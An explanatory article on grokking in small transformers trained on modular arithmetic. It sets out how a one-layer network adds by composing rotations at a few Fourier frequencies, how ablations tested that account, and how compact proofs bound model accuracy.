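# Grokking and reverse-engineered circuits in small transformers

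## What is grokking?

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network first fits its training examples almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on unseen examples. Much later in training, its accuracy on unseen examples climbs, often to 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in small transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. The name comes from a verb that Robert Heinlein coined in the novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, meaning to understand something completely. The networks were trained to fill in small tables of arithmetic. Because both the tables and the networks are so small, researchers could later work out how a grokked network computes its answers.

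### Tables and remainders

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic on a clock face. On a clock with p hours one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by p, so that modulo 5, for instance, 3 + 4 makes 7 and leaves 2. The whole of addition modulo 5 fits into 25 cells:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
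| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

The network trains on the twenty filled cells in this table, which are the training set. The five cells with question marks are the test set, which many papers call the validation set. The network never trains on these, so its accuracy on them shows whether it has learned the rule or only memorized the examples. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku.

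Filling in the missing entries of the table is harder than it looks, because the network receives every number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes after 2, or that the symbols are numbers at all. The network can learn about a symbol only from the equations that contain it. As a result, multiplication modulo a prime p, leaving out zero, is the same problem as addition modulo p − 1. Every nonzero number is a power of one suitable base (modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3), and multiplying powers means adding exponents, so the two tables differ only in the names of their symbols. The same holds for division and subtraction, and networks did need to see about the same share of the table for each of these two operations before they could fill in the rest.

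### A small transformer and how it trains

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The model reads three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's place and zeros everywhere else. The embedding, a matrix of learned weights, turns this list into 128 numbers on which the rest of the network operates. Four attention heads then move information between positions. They compute how much weight to give to a and to b, and bring a mixture of the two to the position of the equals sign. There, the mixture passes through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of 512 units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Finally, the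 unembedding, another matrix, converts the result into 113 logits, which are raw scores for the possible answers 0 to 112. The model predicts the answer with the highest score.

Training needs a measure of error. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which turns the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer c:

loss = −log( e^(logit of c) / sum over all answers k of e^(logit of k) ),

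averaged over the training examples. A network that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of about 4.7, and one that is both certain and right has a loss near zero. At every step an optimizer (Adam is a common one) nudges each weight in a direction that lowers this number.

Cross-entropy alone has no natural stopping point. Once the network gets every training example right, it can still lower the loss by making its logits larger, and larger weights do that. Weight decay pulls the other way by shrinking all weights slightly at every step, by a tenth of a percent with the settings that Nanda and colleagues used. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write it as a penalty, so that training minimizes

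cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all the weights and α sets how strongly size counts against fit.

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), then rose to nearly 100%. The same pattern appeared from all five of their random starting points. They wanted a mechanistic explanation of the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computation that its weights and activations carry out. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network produces for a given input. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation, and the circuit they found adds by composing rotations on circles.

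### The experiments of 2022

Power and colleagues had used a slightly bigger transformer, with 2 layers, a width of 128, 4 attention heads and about 400,000 weights outside the embedding. Their tables covered addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials modulo 97, and products in S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In each run they trained the model on a random share of the table and held back the rest.

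The best-known run is division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. (Modulo 5, 3/2 is 4, because 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.) Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and was near perfect only around step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, as the network put less and less probability on the right answers to questions it had not seen, and then fell.

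Power and colleagues made that run deliberately extreme to show how late generalization can begin. They used Adam without weight decay and trained for ten times their usual number of steps. Most of their other experiments used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps. The run shows that a network can grok with no explicit pressure towards small weights, whereas Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their own set-up once they removed regularization (weight decay and similar techniques). Any explanation of the delay has to account for both results.

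Power and colleagues also found an early hint of how these networks work internally. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition in two dimensions, the numbers lay along a ring, in the order produced by repeatedly adding 8. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

### When it happens

The long delay is typical of training sets that are only just big enough. On S5, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a factor of roughly five to eight between 30% and 25%. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves run close together and there is little or no grokking.

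Within a certain range, a smaller training set made training take longer but still produced a perfectly accurate model, whereas in ordinary supervised learning less data usually makes the finished model less accurate. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same pattern on modular arithmetic, with generalization coming later as the share of data used for training drops from about 33% to 31% and 30%. Below some share, the network does not generalize within the training budget. Varma and colleagues proposed a critical dataset size to explain this, as part of a theory of why generalization comes late.

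*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested how much training data a transformer of about 12,000 parameters needed to learn the rule a·b + c·d modulo 10. None of five runs generalized when trained on 10% of the possible inputs, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%. The preprint also shows why it is risky to draw conclusions from one training curve. Changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order in which the computer rounds its sums, flipped the outcome of 49 out of 300 runs between success and failure, with no detectable change in the overall success rate. Ootani counted a run as a success if its accuracy on held-out inputs reached 70%, however soon, and training accuracy in these runs was only slightly ahead of held-out accuracy. The results are therefore evidence about whether such a network generalizes, but they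 provide little evidence about how long generalization is delayed.

Weight decay had the largest effect of anything Power and colleagues tried on S5. It more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives, including dropout (switching off random units during training), added noise and different learning rates. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less.

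Model size also affects whether generalization is delayed. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half the table of modular division. Among the models that learned the task, the smaller ones generalized without delay, even when they had room to memorize the entire training set. Only models above a certain size fit the training data first and generalized later in all ten runs. For the primes 197 and 199, whose tables are about four times as large as the one for 97, no sampled size did so in all ten runs. This is consistent with the older observation that plentiful data eliminates the delay.

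Grokking also depends on the rule in the table. Symmetric operations such as x + y tended to need less data than close relatives like x − y, where order counts. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' networks memorized the training examples but did not generalize within their budget, even when trained on up to 95% of the table. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found that one-layer transformers grokked (a + b)² + a + b with 30% of the table but needed 80% for a² + ab + b² and 90% for a³ + ab. The three formulas look about equally complicated, but the easy one depends on a and b only through their sum.

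Doshi and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*. They conjecture that standard training reaches perfect test accuracy on rules of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), which transform each input separately, add the results, and transform the sum. Multiplication has this form because logarithms turn it into addition. They also built a network from hand-computed weights that handles arbitrary modular polynomials, including those on which ordinary training fails. A suitably designed network can therefore represent these rules, but ordinary training doesn't find the weights that do so. Experiments support the conjecture, but there is no proof, and the 80% figure for a² + ab + b² suggests that the boundary between learnable and unlearnable rules depends partly on how much of the table is used for training.

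### Overfitting, double descent and where to draw the line

For its first 100,000 steps, the division run looks like ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but does badly on everything else. Stopping early, the standard remedy, would have left a network that had memorized half the table and failed on the other half. The accuracy curves of a network that will grok and one that never will can look alike for a very long time.

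The network also had enough capacity to memorize its training data. When Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones, training accuracy still reached 100% every time, so a lack of capacity cannot be what forces the network to find the rule. Up to 1,000 false equations did not noticeably harm generalization on the rest. Long training does not always bring late improvement of this kind. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, training for many more epochs on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, made a negligible difference to test accuracy.

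Double descent resembles grokking more closely. In double descent, the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as models grow or training lengthens, with the second fall starting around the point where the model can only just fit its training data. The validation loss in the division run also falls a second time. Power and colleagues still thought the two phenomena might be distinct, because their second descent came long after the training loss had become very small (tens of thousands of epochs later in some experiments), and because validation accuracy stayed at chance and then rose, without a fall and recovery.

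The definition leaves open how long the delay must be and how steep the rise. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, ask only for a non-trivial gap between the epoch at which training error becomes low and the epoch at which validation error does, and they accept gentle rises along with sudden ones. On that reading they also found grokking outside neural networks, in Gaussian processes (a statistical method for fitting curves) and even in linear regression, though the linear case took specially chosen starting weights. Others sort training runs into classes. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, distinguish comprehension, grokking, memorization and confusion, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) puts numbers on the four:

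| Phase | Final training accuracy at least 95% | Final validation accuracy at least 95% | Validation accuracy at least 50% when training accuracy first reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | yes |
| Grokking | yes | yes | no |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

The cut-offs are conventions, and studies that use different ones will classify borderline runs differently. The division run would count as grokking under any of them. The memorization label also depends on how long a run is trained. If the division run had been stopped at 100,000 steps, it would have been classified as memorization.

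### What a finite table makes possible

Unlike a language model, a network trained on modular addition can be tested on every possible input. Nanda and colleagues measured test accuracy on all of the roughly 8,900 pairs they had left out of training, so the figure has no sampling error.

One can also compute the best accuracy any learner could achieve. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, removed whole rows from the training table for addition modulo 10. If a symbol never occurs as the first number in training, the data do not determine what it means in that position, so the ten cells of its row cannot be recovered. With one, two or three such rows in a test set of 30 cells, the best achievable accuracy falls from 100% to 71%, 43% and 14%, respectively. None of 144 trained networks, the largest with 50 million parameters, beat its limit by more than chance would allow. A low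 score can therefore mean either that the training set did not determine the answer or that the network missed a rule that the training set did determine. With a complete table, one can tell which.

Having the complete set of inputs also helps researchers explain how a trained network adds. For addition modulo 113, they can compare a proposed algorithm's predictions with what the network computes on all 12,769 pairs.

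## How does the trained network add?

The network places each number on a circle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock algorithm, because a clock's hour hand moves in the same way. Three hours after 10 o'clock, the hand has moved three twelfths of a turn, to 1. Nanda and colleagues, who had found the method in the weights of their network, called it Fourier multiplication. Some networks of similar design use a different method, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm.

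The network implements the Clock algorithm with arithmetic on sines and cosines, doing so on several circles at once.

### Numbers as angles

Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a then corresponds to the point (cos wa, sin wa), which lies on a circle at an angle of wa radians.

With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go once round the circle in their usual order. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn, so the numbers go round 14 times. No two land on the same point, because 113 is prime. Numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, because eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn. This is consistent with the ring that Power and colleagues had plotted, where the numbers appear in the order produced by repeatedly adding 8. Modulo 97, a frequency of 12 puts numbers that differ by 8 next to each other, because 8 × 12 = 96.

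The frequencies k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so the values from 1 to 112 make only 56 distinct frequencies available to the network.

On such a circle, a number and its remainder after division by 113 are at the same point, because adding 113 to a number adds 113w = 2πk to its angle, which is exactly k full turns. The network therefore needs no separate step for sums above 112. For a = 50 and b = 80, the sum 130 and the correct answer 17 are at the same point at every frequency.

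The embedding stores the sines and cosines in a lookup table. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector selects one of the matrix's columns, so the embedding matrix works as a table with one entry per number. It holds 113 values of each wave, and the network doesn't need to compute them from the input number.

### Adding the angles

For each frequency w, the network now holds cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. From these it must compute the cosine and sine of w(a+b), the angle of the sum.

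Write α for wa and β for wb. Turning the plane through the angle β moves the point (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β), and the point (0, 1) to (−sin β, cos β). The point (cos α, sin α) is cos α times the first of these starting points plus sin α times the second. A rotation preserves such combinations, so the point lands on

cos α · (cos β, sin β) + sin α · (−sin β, cos β).

It started at the angle α and turned through β, so it must also be the point (cos(α+β), sin(α+β)). Matching the two coordinates gives the addition formulas:

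cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

At frequency 14, the number 50 lies 22/113 of a turn round the circle, because 14 × 50 = 700, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113. Its coordinates are (0.341, 0.940). The number 80 lies at 103/113 of a turn, with coordinates (0.849, −0.528). The first formula gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528, about 0.786, and the second gives about 0.619. The point (0.786, 0.619) lies 12/113 of a turn round the circle, which is the position of 17, because 14 × 17 = 238 leaves a remainder of 12.

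### Scoring every candidate

The network does not convert the resulting point back into a number directly. It gives each candidate answer c a score that depends on how far c lies from the point, namely cos(w(a+b−c)). This follows from the first addition formula, with w(a+b) and −wc as the two angles. The cosine of −wc equals the cosine of wc, and the sine changes sign, so

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).

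For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as weights. The right-hand side is then a weighted sum of two quantities the network already has, so the last matrices can compute it for all 113 candidates at once. The score is 1 when c is the right answer, meaning that a+b−c is a multiple of 113, and less than 1 for every other candidate.

The network computes such a score at each of its key frequencies, the few that it uses out of the 56, and adds them up:

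logit of c ≈ sum over key frequencies k of A_k · cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

where w_k = 2πk/113 and A_k is a positive number that sets how much frequency k contributes. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) derives the same formula for a transformer that multiplies, with exponents in place of the numbers themselves. At the right answer every cosine equals 1 and the terms all add up. At a wrong answer the cosines differ from one frequency to the next and partly cancel.

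### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic, a single frequency would always rank the right answer first, but only by a tiny margin. At frequency 14, the right answer, 17, scores 1, and the candidate 25, which is 8 away, scores cos(2π · 14 · 8/113), or 0.998. The margin is the same at every other frequency because the 113 points are always evenly spaced, so the right answer's two neighbours are always 1/113 of a turn away and score 0.998. Changing the frequency only changes which numbers those neighbours are.

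Combining frequencies works because the close rivals on one circle are usually far apart on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights on all five, the scores for 50 + 80 come out as follows:

| Frequency | Candidate 17 (right) | Candidate 25 (8 away) | Candidate 33 (16 away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
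| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 puts the candidate 25 almost directly opposite the right answer, which cancels the near tie at frequency 14. It does little to lower the score of 33, which is close to the right answer at both frequencies, but frequency 52 does lower it. (Nanda and colleagues give −0.56 for the value at frequency 52, but the formula yields −0.65. Their argument is unaffected.) With equal weights, the highest-scoring wrong candidates are 33 and 1, which are both 16 away from the right answer.

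The margin matters because the loss depends on differences between logits. For the right answer to be 100 times as probable as a rival, its logit must be about 4.6 higher. With frequency 14 alone, the margin is about 0.0015, so the network would have to multiply its logits by roughly 3,000. With all five frequencies, the margin is 2.41 and a factor of about 2 is enough. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Small errors could also erase a margin of 0.0015, and a trained network computes these waves only approximately.

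The five frequencies appear to be arbitrary. Nanda and colleagues trained four other networks from different random starting points. Each used three or four key frequencies, and the sets differed from run to run. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

### Finding the waves in the weights

Nobody told the network to use sines and cosines, so Nanda and colleagues had to detect them in matrices that look like tables of unrelated numbers. Their main tool was the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 numbers f(0), ..., f(112) equals a constant plus 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves, each with its own amplitude. That makes 113 amplitudes for 113 numbers, so the rewriting loses nothing. To find the amplitude of the cosine wave with frequency k, one multiplies the list by that wave, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

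amplitude = (2/113) · sum over x of f(x) · cos(2πkx/113).

The other waves contribute nothing, because when any two different waves are multiplied in this way, the products add up to zero over all 113 positions. A list without any pattern contains a little of every wave, so a list that contains only a few has a regular structure.

Each of the 128 rows of the embedding matrix is a list of 113 numbers, one per input symbol. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each row and measured the total size of the waves at each frequency. Only six of the 56 frequencies had waves of more than negligible size. Five of these, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, also appeared in later parts of the network.

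Quantities further into the network depend on both a and b, so they need a Fourier transform over both inputs. This gives 12,769 components, most of them products of a wave in a and a wave in b. In the logits, only 20 had a significant size. These were the products of sines and cosines in the addition formulas, four for each of the five key frequencies.

Periodic patterns suggest the Clock algorithm but do not establish it, since a network could work with waves and combine them in some other way. More specific evidence comes from the last two matrices, the one that carries the neurons' outputs back to a vector of 128 numbers and the unembedding. Nothing non-linear happens between them, so they multiply into a single matrix of 113 rows and 512 columns, which maps neurons straight to logits. (A second path carries the neurons' input past them to the output, but it contributes little to the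 logits.)

A matrix of this size can have a rank of up to 113, which would mean that the logits respond to 113 independent weighted sums of the neurons. The network's matrix has a rank of approximately 10. Nanda and colleagues approximated it as

sum over the five key frequencies of cos(w_k c) · u_k + sin(w_k c) · v_k,

where u_k and v_k are each a list of 512 weights, one per neuron, and c numbers the rows. What this approximation leaves out amounts to less than 0.55% of the matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The logits therefore depend on the neurons almost entirely through ten weighted sums, and the network multiplies each of these by the cosine or sine of w_k c, as the scoring formula requires.

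If the network runs the Clock algorithm, the weighted sum given by u_k should equal some multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)), and the one given by v_k the same multiple of sin(w_k(a+b)). The shape of the output matrix doesn't guarantee this, because it leaves open what the neurons compute. Nanda and colleagues calculated the ten sums for all pairs of inputs and transformed them. The two largest coefficients in each were:

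| Frequency | u_k: cos·cos | u_k: sin·sin | Variance explained by cos(w_k(a+b)) | v_k: sin·cos | v_k: cos·sin | Variance explained by sin(w_k(a+b)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% | 44.1 | 44.1 | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% | 41.8 | 41.8 | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% | 44.5 | 44.5 | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% | 67.8 | 67.8 | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% | 64.5 | 64.5 | 98.2% |

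In each heading, the first function applies to w_k a and the second to w_k b. The addition formula for cosine requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the formula for sine requires two equal coefficients. The signs are right in all ten cases, and the sizes within a pair differ by at most about 8%. The variance explained is the share of the variation in the neurons' output along each direction, over all input pairs, that a single multiple of the predicted wave reproduces. It lies between 93% and 98%, so the fit is close, but the predicted wave doesn't account for the remaining few percent.

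The coefficients also show that the network weights frequencies 42 and 52 roughly one and a half times as much as the others, whereas the worked example weighted all frequencies equally. With the cosines weighted this way, the strongest wrong candidate still gets only about half the score of the right one.

A similar fit works for the full output, which consists of 113 logits for each of the 12,769 input pairs, or about 1.4 million numbers. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w_k(a+b−c)) accounts for 95% of the variance in these logits, with only the five weights A_k left to fit.

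### Two heads that multiply and two that amplify

Nearly all of the algorithm consists of weighted sums, which matrices compute easily. The exceptions are the products in the addition formulas, such as cos(wa) cos(wb). No weighted sum of the two factors equals their product, so this step needs one of the network's non-linear parts, the attention heads or the neurons.

An attention head can multiply because it scales what it copies. For each number, the head has a vector of values to pass on, V(a) or V(b), and it multiplies this vector by an attention weight. In this network the heads give the equals sign itself only 0.1% to 0.4% of their attention on average, so the weights on a and b add up to almost exactly one. If a receives ½ + g, then b receives ½ − g, and the head's output is

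(½ + g) · V(a) + (½ − g) · V(b) = ½ (V(a) + V(b)) + g · (V(a) − V(b)).

The first term is a plain average. The second is a genuine product, because g depends on the two numbers as well.

A head scores each number by comparing it with the symbol at the position where the head collects its information. That symbol is always the equals sign, so each of the 113 numbers has a fixed score in a given head. A function called the softmax turns the difference between the scores of a and b into the two weights. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's scores follow a wave of a single frequency. Over the range of scores that occur, a straight line accounts for 97.5% of the softmax's variation. As a result, g is close to a multiple of the difference between two waves, one in a and one in b.

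Suppose, as the simplest case, that g is proportional to cos(wa) − cos(wb) and that the values contain sin(wa) and sin(wb). The product term in the head's output is then proportional to

(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb) = ½ sin(2wa) + ½ sin(2wb) − sin(w(a+b)).

The last term is one of the two waves the Clock algorithm needs. Its sign is reversed, which later weights can correct. The other two terms each depend on only one input and are by-products. The waves in the real heads are shifted along the circle, so their products are mixtures of this kind.

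The four heads turn out to do two different jobs:

| Head | Frequency of its attention pattern | Variance explained by that wave | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 99.0% | multiplies waves of frequency 35 |
| 1 | 42 | 98.5% | amplifies, together with head 3 |
| 2 | 52 | 99.1% | multiplies waves of frequency 52 |
| 3 | 42 | 97.9% | amplifies, together with head 1 |

In heads 0 and 2, the values carry almost only the frequency that governs the attention, and the output contains the products described above. Heads 1 and 3 cancel each other's multiplication. When one puts more than half of its attention on a, the other puts correspondingly less on it, and their values are nearly identical. When their outputs are added, the terms with g therefore cancel, leaving V(a) + V(b). These values contain the waves of all five key frequencies, so the pair strengthens the signal from the embedding. Nanda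 and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads make up for it.

### One frequency per neuron

The two multiplying heads cover only frequencies 35 and 52, so the products for 14, 41 and 42 must come mainly from the neurons. The neurons' only non-linear operation is to replace negative sums with zero.

That operation is enough in principle. A square contains a product, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², and a few neurons with different thresholds can approximate the curve of a square by joining straight segments. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses this to build an adding network by hand, starting from the identity

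cos(α+β) = ½ [(cos α + cos β)² − (sin α + sin β)² − (cos 2α + cos 2β)].

Eight neurons approximate each square to within 1/49, and the whole construction uses 36 neurons per frequency, so five frequencies would need 180 neurons, fewer than the 512 in the trained network. The construction proves that such neurons can form the required waves, but a trained network may arrange them differently.

Most neurons in the trained network each depend mainly on one key frequency. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation, over all input pairs, by a degree-two polynomial in the sine and cosine of each input at a single key frequency. Such a polynomial can contain a constant, these four waves, and products of two of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the best single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance.

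The output weights are divided by frequency in the same way. Of the 433 neurons, 44 belong to frequency 14, and their weights to the logits consist almost entirely of sine and cosine waves of that frequency. The same is true of the other groups and their frequencies. The network therefore contains five largely separate adding circuits. They share the embedding and the attention heads, and the network combines their results only at the logits, by summing them.

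*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that neurons in simpler two-layer networks also have one frequency each, and that the phase of a neuron's output weights was twice the phase of its input weights. The phase of a wave is the angle by which it is shifted along the circle. The doubling makes sense because a neuron that responds most strongly when a and b both lie at some angle should favour the answer at the sum of the two, which is double that angle.

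The 2023 analysis of the transformer established which waves go into the layer of neurons and which come out. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this analysis did not explain how the neurons turn the input waves into the output waves.

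## How was the explanation tested, and how complete is it?

The waves in the network's weights fit the Clock algorithm closely, but this doesn't prove that the network relies on them. Nanda and colleagues tested this by ablation, removing parts of the computation or replacing them with the formulas the algorithm predicts, then measuring the loss again.

### Removing and replacing parts

The intact network has a test loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷. A loss this small nearly equals the probability that the network gives to wrong answers, so all the wrong answers together get about one part in four million. The interventions below keep or substitute what the Clock algorithm says should matter:

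| Intervention | Test loss (× 10⁻⁷) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | – |
| A straight line in place of the softmax in the attention heads | 2.12 | −12% |
| Formulas in place of 433 neurons | 2.48 | +3% |
| Neurons reduced to their cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) terms | 0.55 | −77% |
| Only the ten output directions kept | 1.19 | −51% |
| Only the key frequencies kept in the logits | 0.72 | −70% |
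| Five weighted cosines in place of the logits | 0.47 | −80% |

One change replaces each of 433 neurons with a degree-two polynomial in waves of a single frequency. Another keeps only the ten output directions, which are the weighted sums through which the neurons affect the logits. A third keeps only the key frequencies, deleting all but 40 of the 12,769 components of the logits. None of these changes appreciably harms the model's performance, and most lower the loss.

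When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten output directions and kept everything else that the neurons compute, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from uniform guessing (ln 113, about 4.73). Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while deleting any one of the other 51 did no harm. Those 51 deletions serve as a control, showing that removing a frequency doesn't always damage the network's performance.

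The four networks trained from other random starting points gave the same result. Removing their key frequencies raised their losses to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered the losses from just over 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.6 × 10⁻⁷. Applying the same two deletions to snapshots taken during training gives the excluded and restricted loss, which track how the circuit develops.

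### Why a lower loss is not a perfect score

Deleting nearly all the components of the logits, leaving only those at the key frequencies, lowers the network's loss by 70%. This supports the explanation, because it shows that the key frequencies are sufficient for the answers and that the other components don't help on unseen pairs. But it also shows that the explanation is incomplete, since an exact description of the network would reproduce its loss. The deleted components slightly harmed the predictions, and the Clock algorithm doesn't explain what they were doing.

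The effect is real but modest. When the right answer has nearly all the probability, the loss falls exponentially as the gap between the right logit and its rivals grows. Widening the gap by about 1.2 cuts the loss by 70%, and a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ implies typical gaps of roughly 15 to 20. Deleting the components therefore shifts the logits by a small fraction of the gap. This agrees with the earlier finding that five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the logits.

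The account omits some things that are useful to the network. The path that carries information around the layer of neurons plays no part in the Clock algorithm, but setting it to zero raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, without changing the accuracy. The test of the neuron formulas left unchanged the 79 neurons that no single frequency describes well, so it provides no evidence about what they do. Nanda later acknowledged that the team had not fully understood some details of even this model.

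Deleting frequencies from the logits shows which waves the network's answers depend on, but not how it computes them, since a different computation could produce the same waves. Replacing neurons with polynomials comes closer to testing the mechanism, but Nanda and colleagues fitted the polynomials to the neurons' outputs on every pair of inputs, so the polynomials describe those outputs without explaining them.

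### Proofs that are shorter than the table

Anyone can measure the network's accuracy exactly by running it on all 12,769 pairs, without understanding how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this as the baseline for a test of explanations. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should let someone prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy with less computation than running every input. Such a proof is called a compact proof.

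The proof consists of a procedure that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true accuracy. Running the procedure on a particular network therefore gives a proven lower bound on its accuracy. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the procedure. Two extreme proofs are always available. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation but is useless, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation.

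An ordinary ablation replaces the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out with zero or an average value. A proof must allow for the worst values those parts could take, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. A part that looks like harmless noise in an ordinary ablation can therefore ruin a proof.

The test used 151 small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head and no layer of neurons, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest numbers in the input are 40 and 39, most of the attention goes to 40, and the network outputs 40.

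There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. One way to shorten the proof relies on attention blending the numbers it reads. For an input with four different numbers, the proof considers the simpler inputs that contain only its largest number, its last number and one of the others. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original input, because its output there is a blend of its outputs on the simpler ones. The proof then needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

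Even cheaper proofs use the attention pattern itself. A number far below the maximum gets almost no attention, so it hardly matters which number it is. The proof can lump all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst one. Gross and colleagues constructed 102 proof strategies in all, including these:

| Proof strategy | Operations, approximately | Proved accuracy, average of 151 networks |
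|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Lump small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from deviations | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Lump small numbers, and approximate the attention scores by their main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Proofs shorter than the second strategy's are much weaker.

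The difference between the proved accuracies of 70.2% and 34.9% shows how knowledge of the mechanism enters a proof. Suppose the margin by which the network is right is the sum of two terms, one depending on x and y and the other on y and z. Minimizing each term separately takes little computation, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, so their sum can be lower than any margin the network produces. If the second term hardly depends on z, one can add its average over z to the first term and bound only the small deviation from that average separately. This doubles the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation, but it requires first discovering that z hardly matters.

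More accurate explanations also gave tighter bounds. Some of the proofs that need less computation assume that the table of attention scores is close to a single pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the number. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fit this pattern more closely. Even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, though, the closeness of fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bounds.

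The main obstacle was the accumulation of unexplained error. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and approximating that product by one pattern leaves only a small error. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated the individual matrices and assumed that their errors combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing useful. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. To exclude the worst case, a proof must show why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation a person could understand. The problem would probably get worse with every additional layer.

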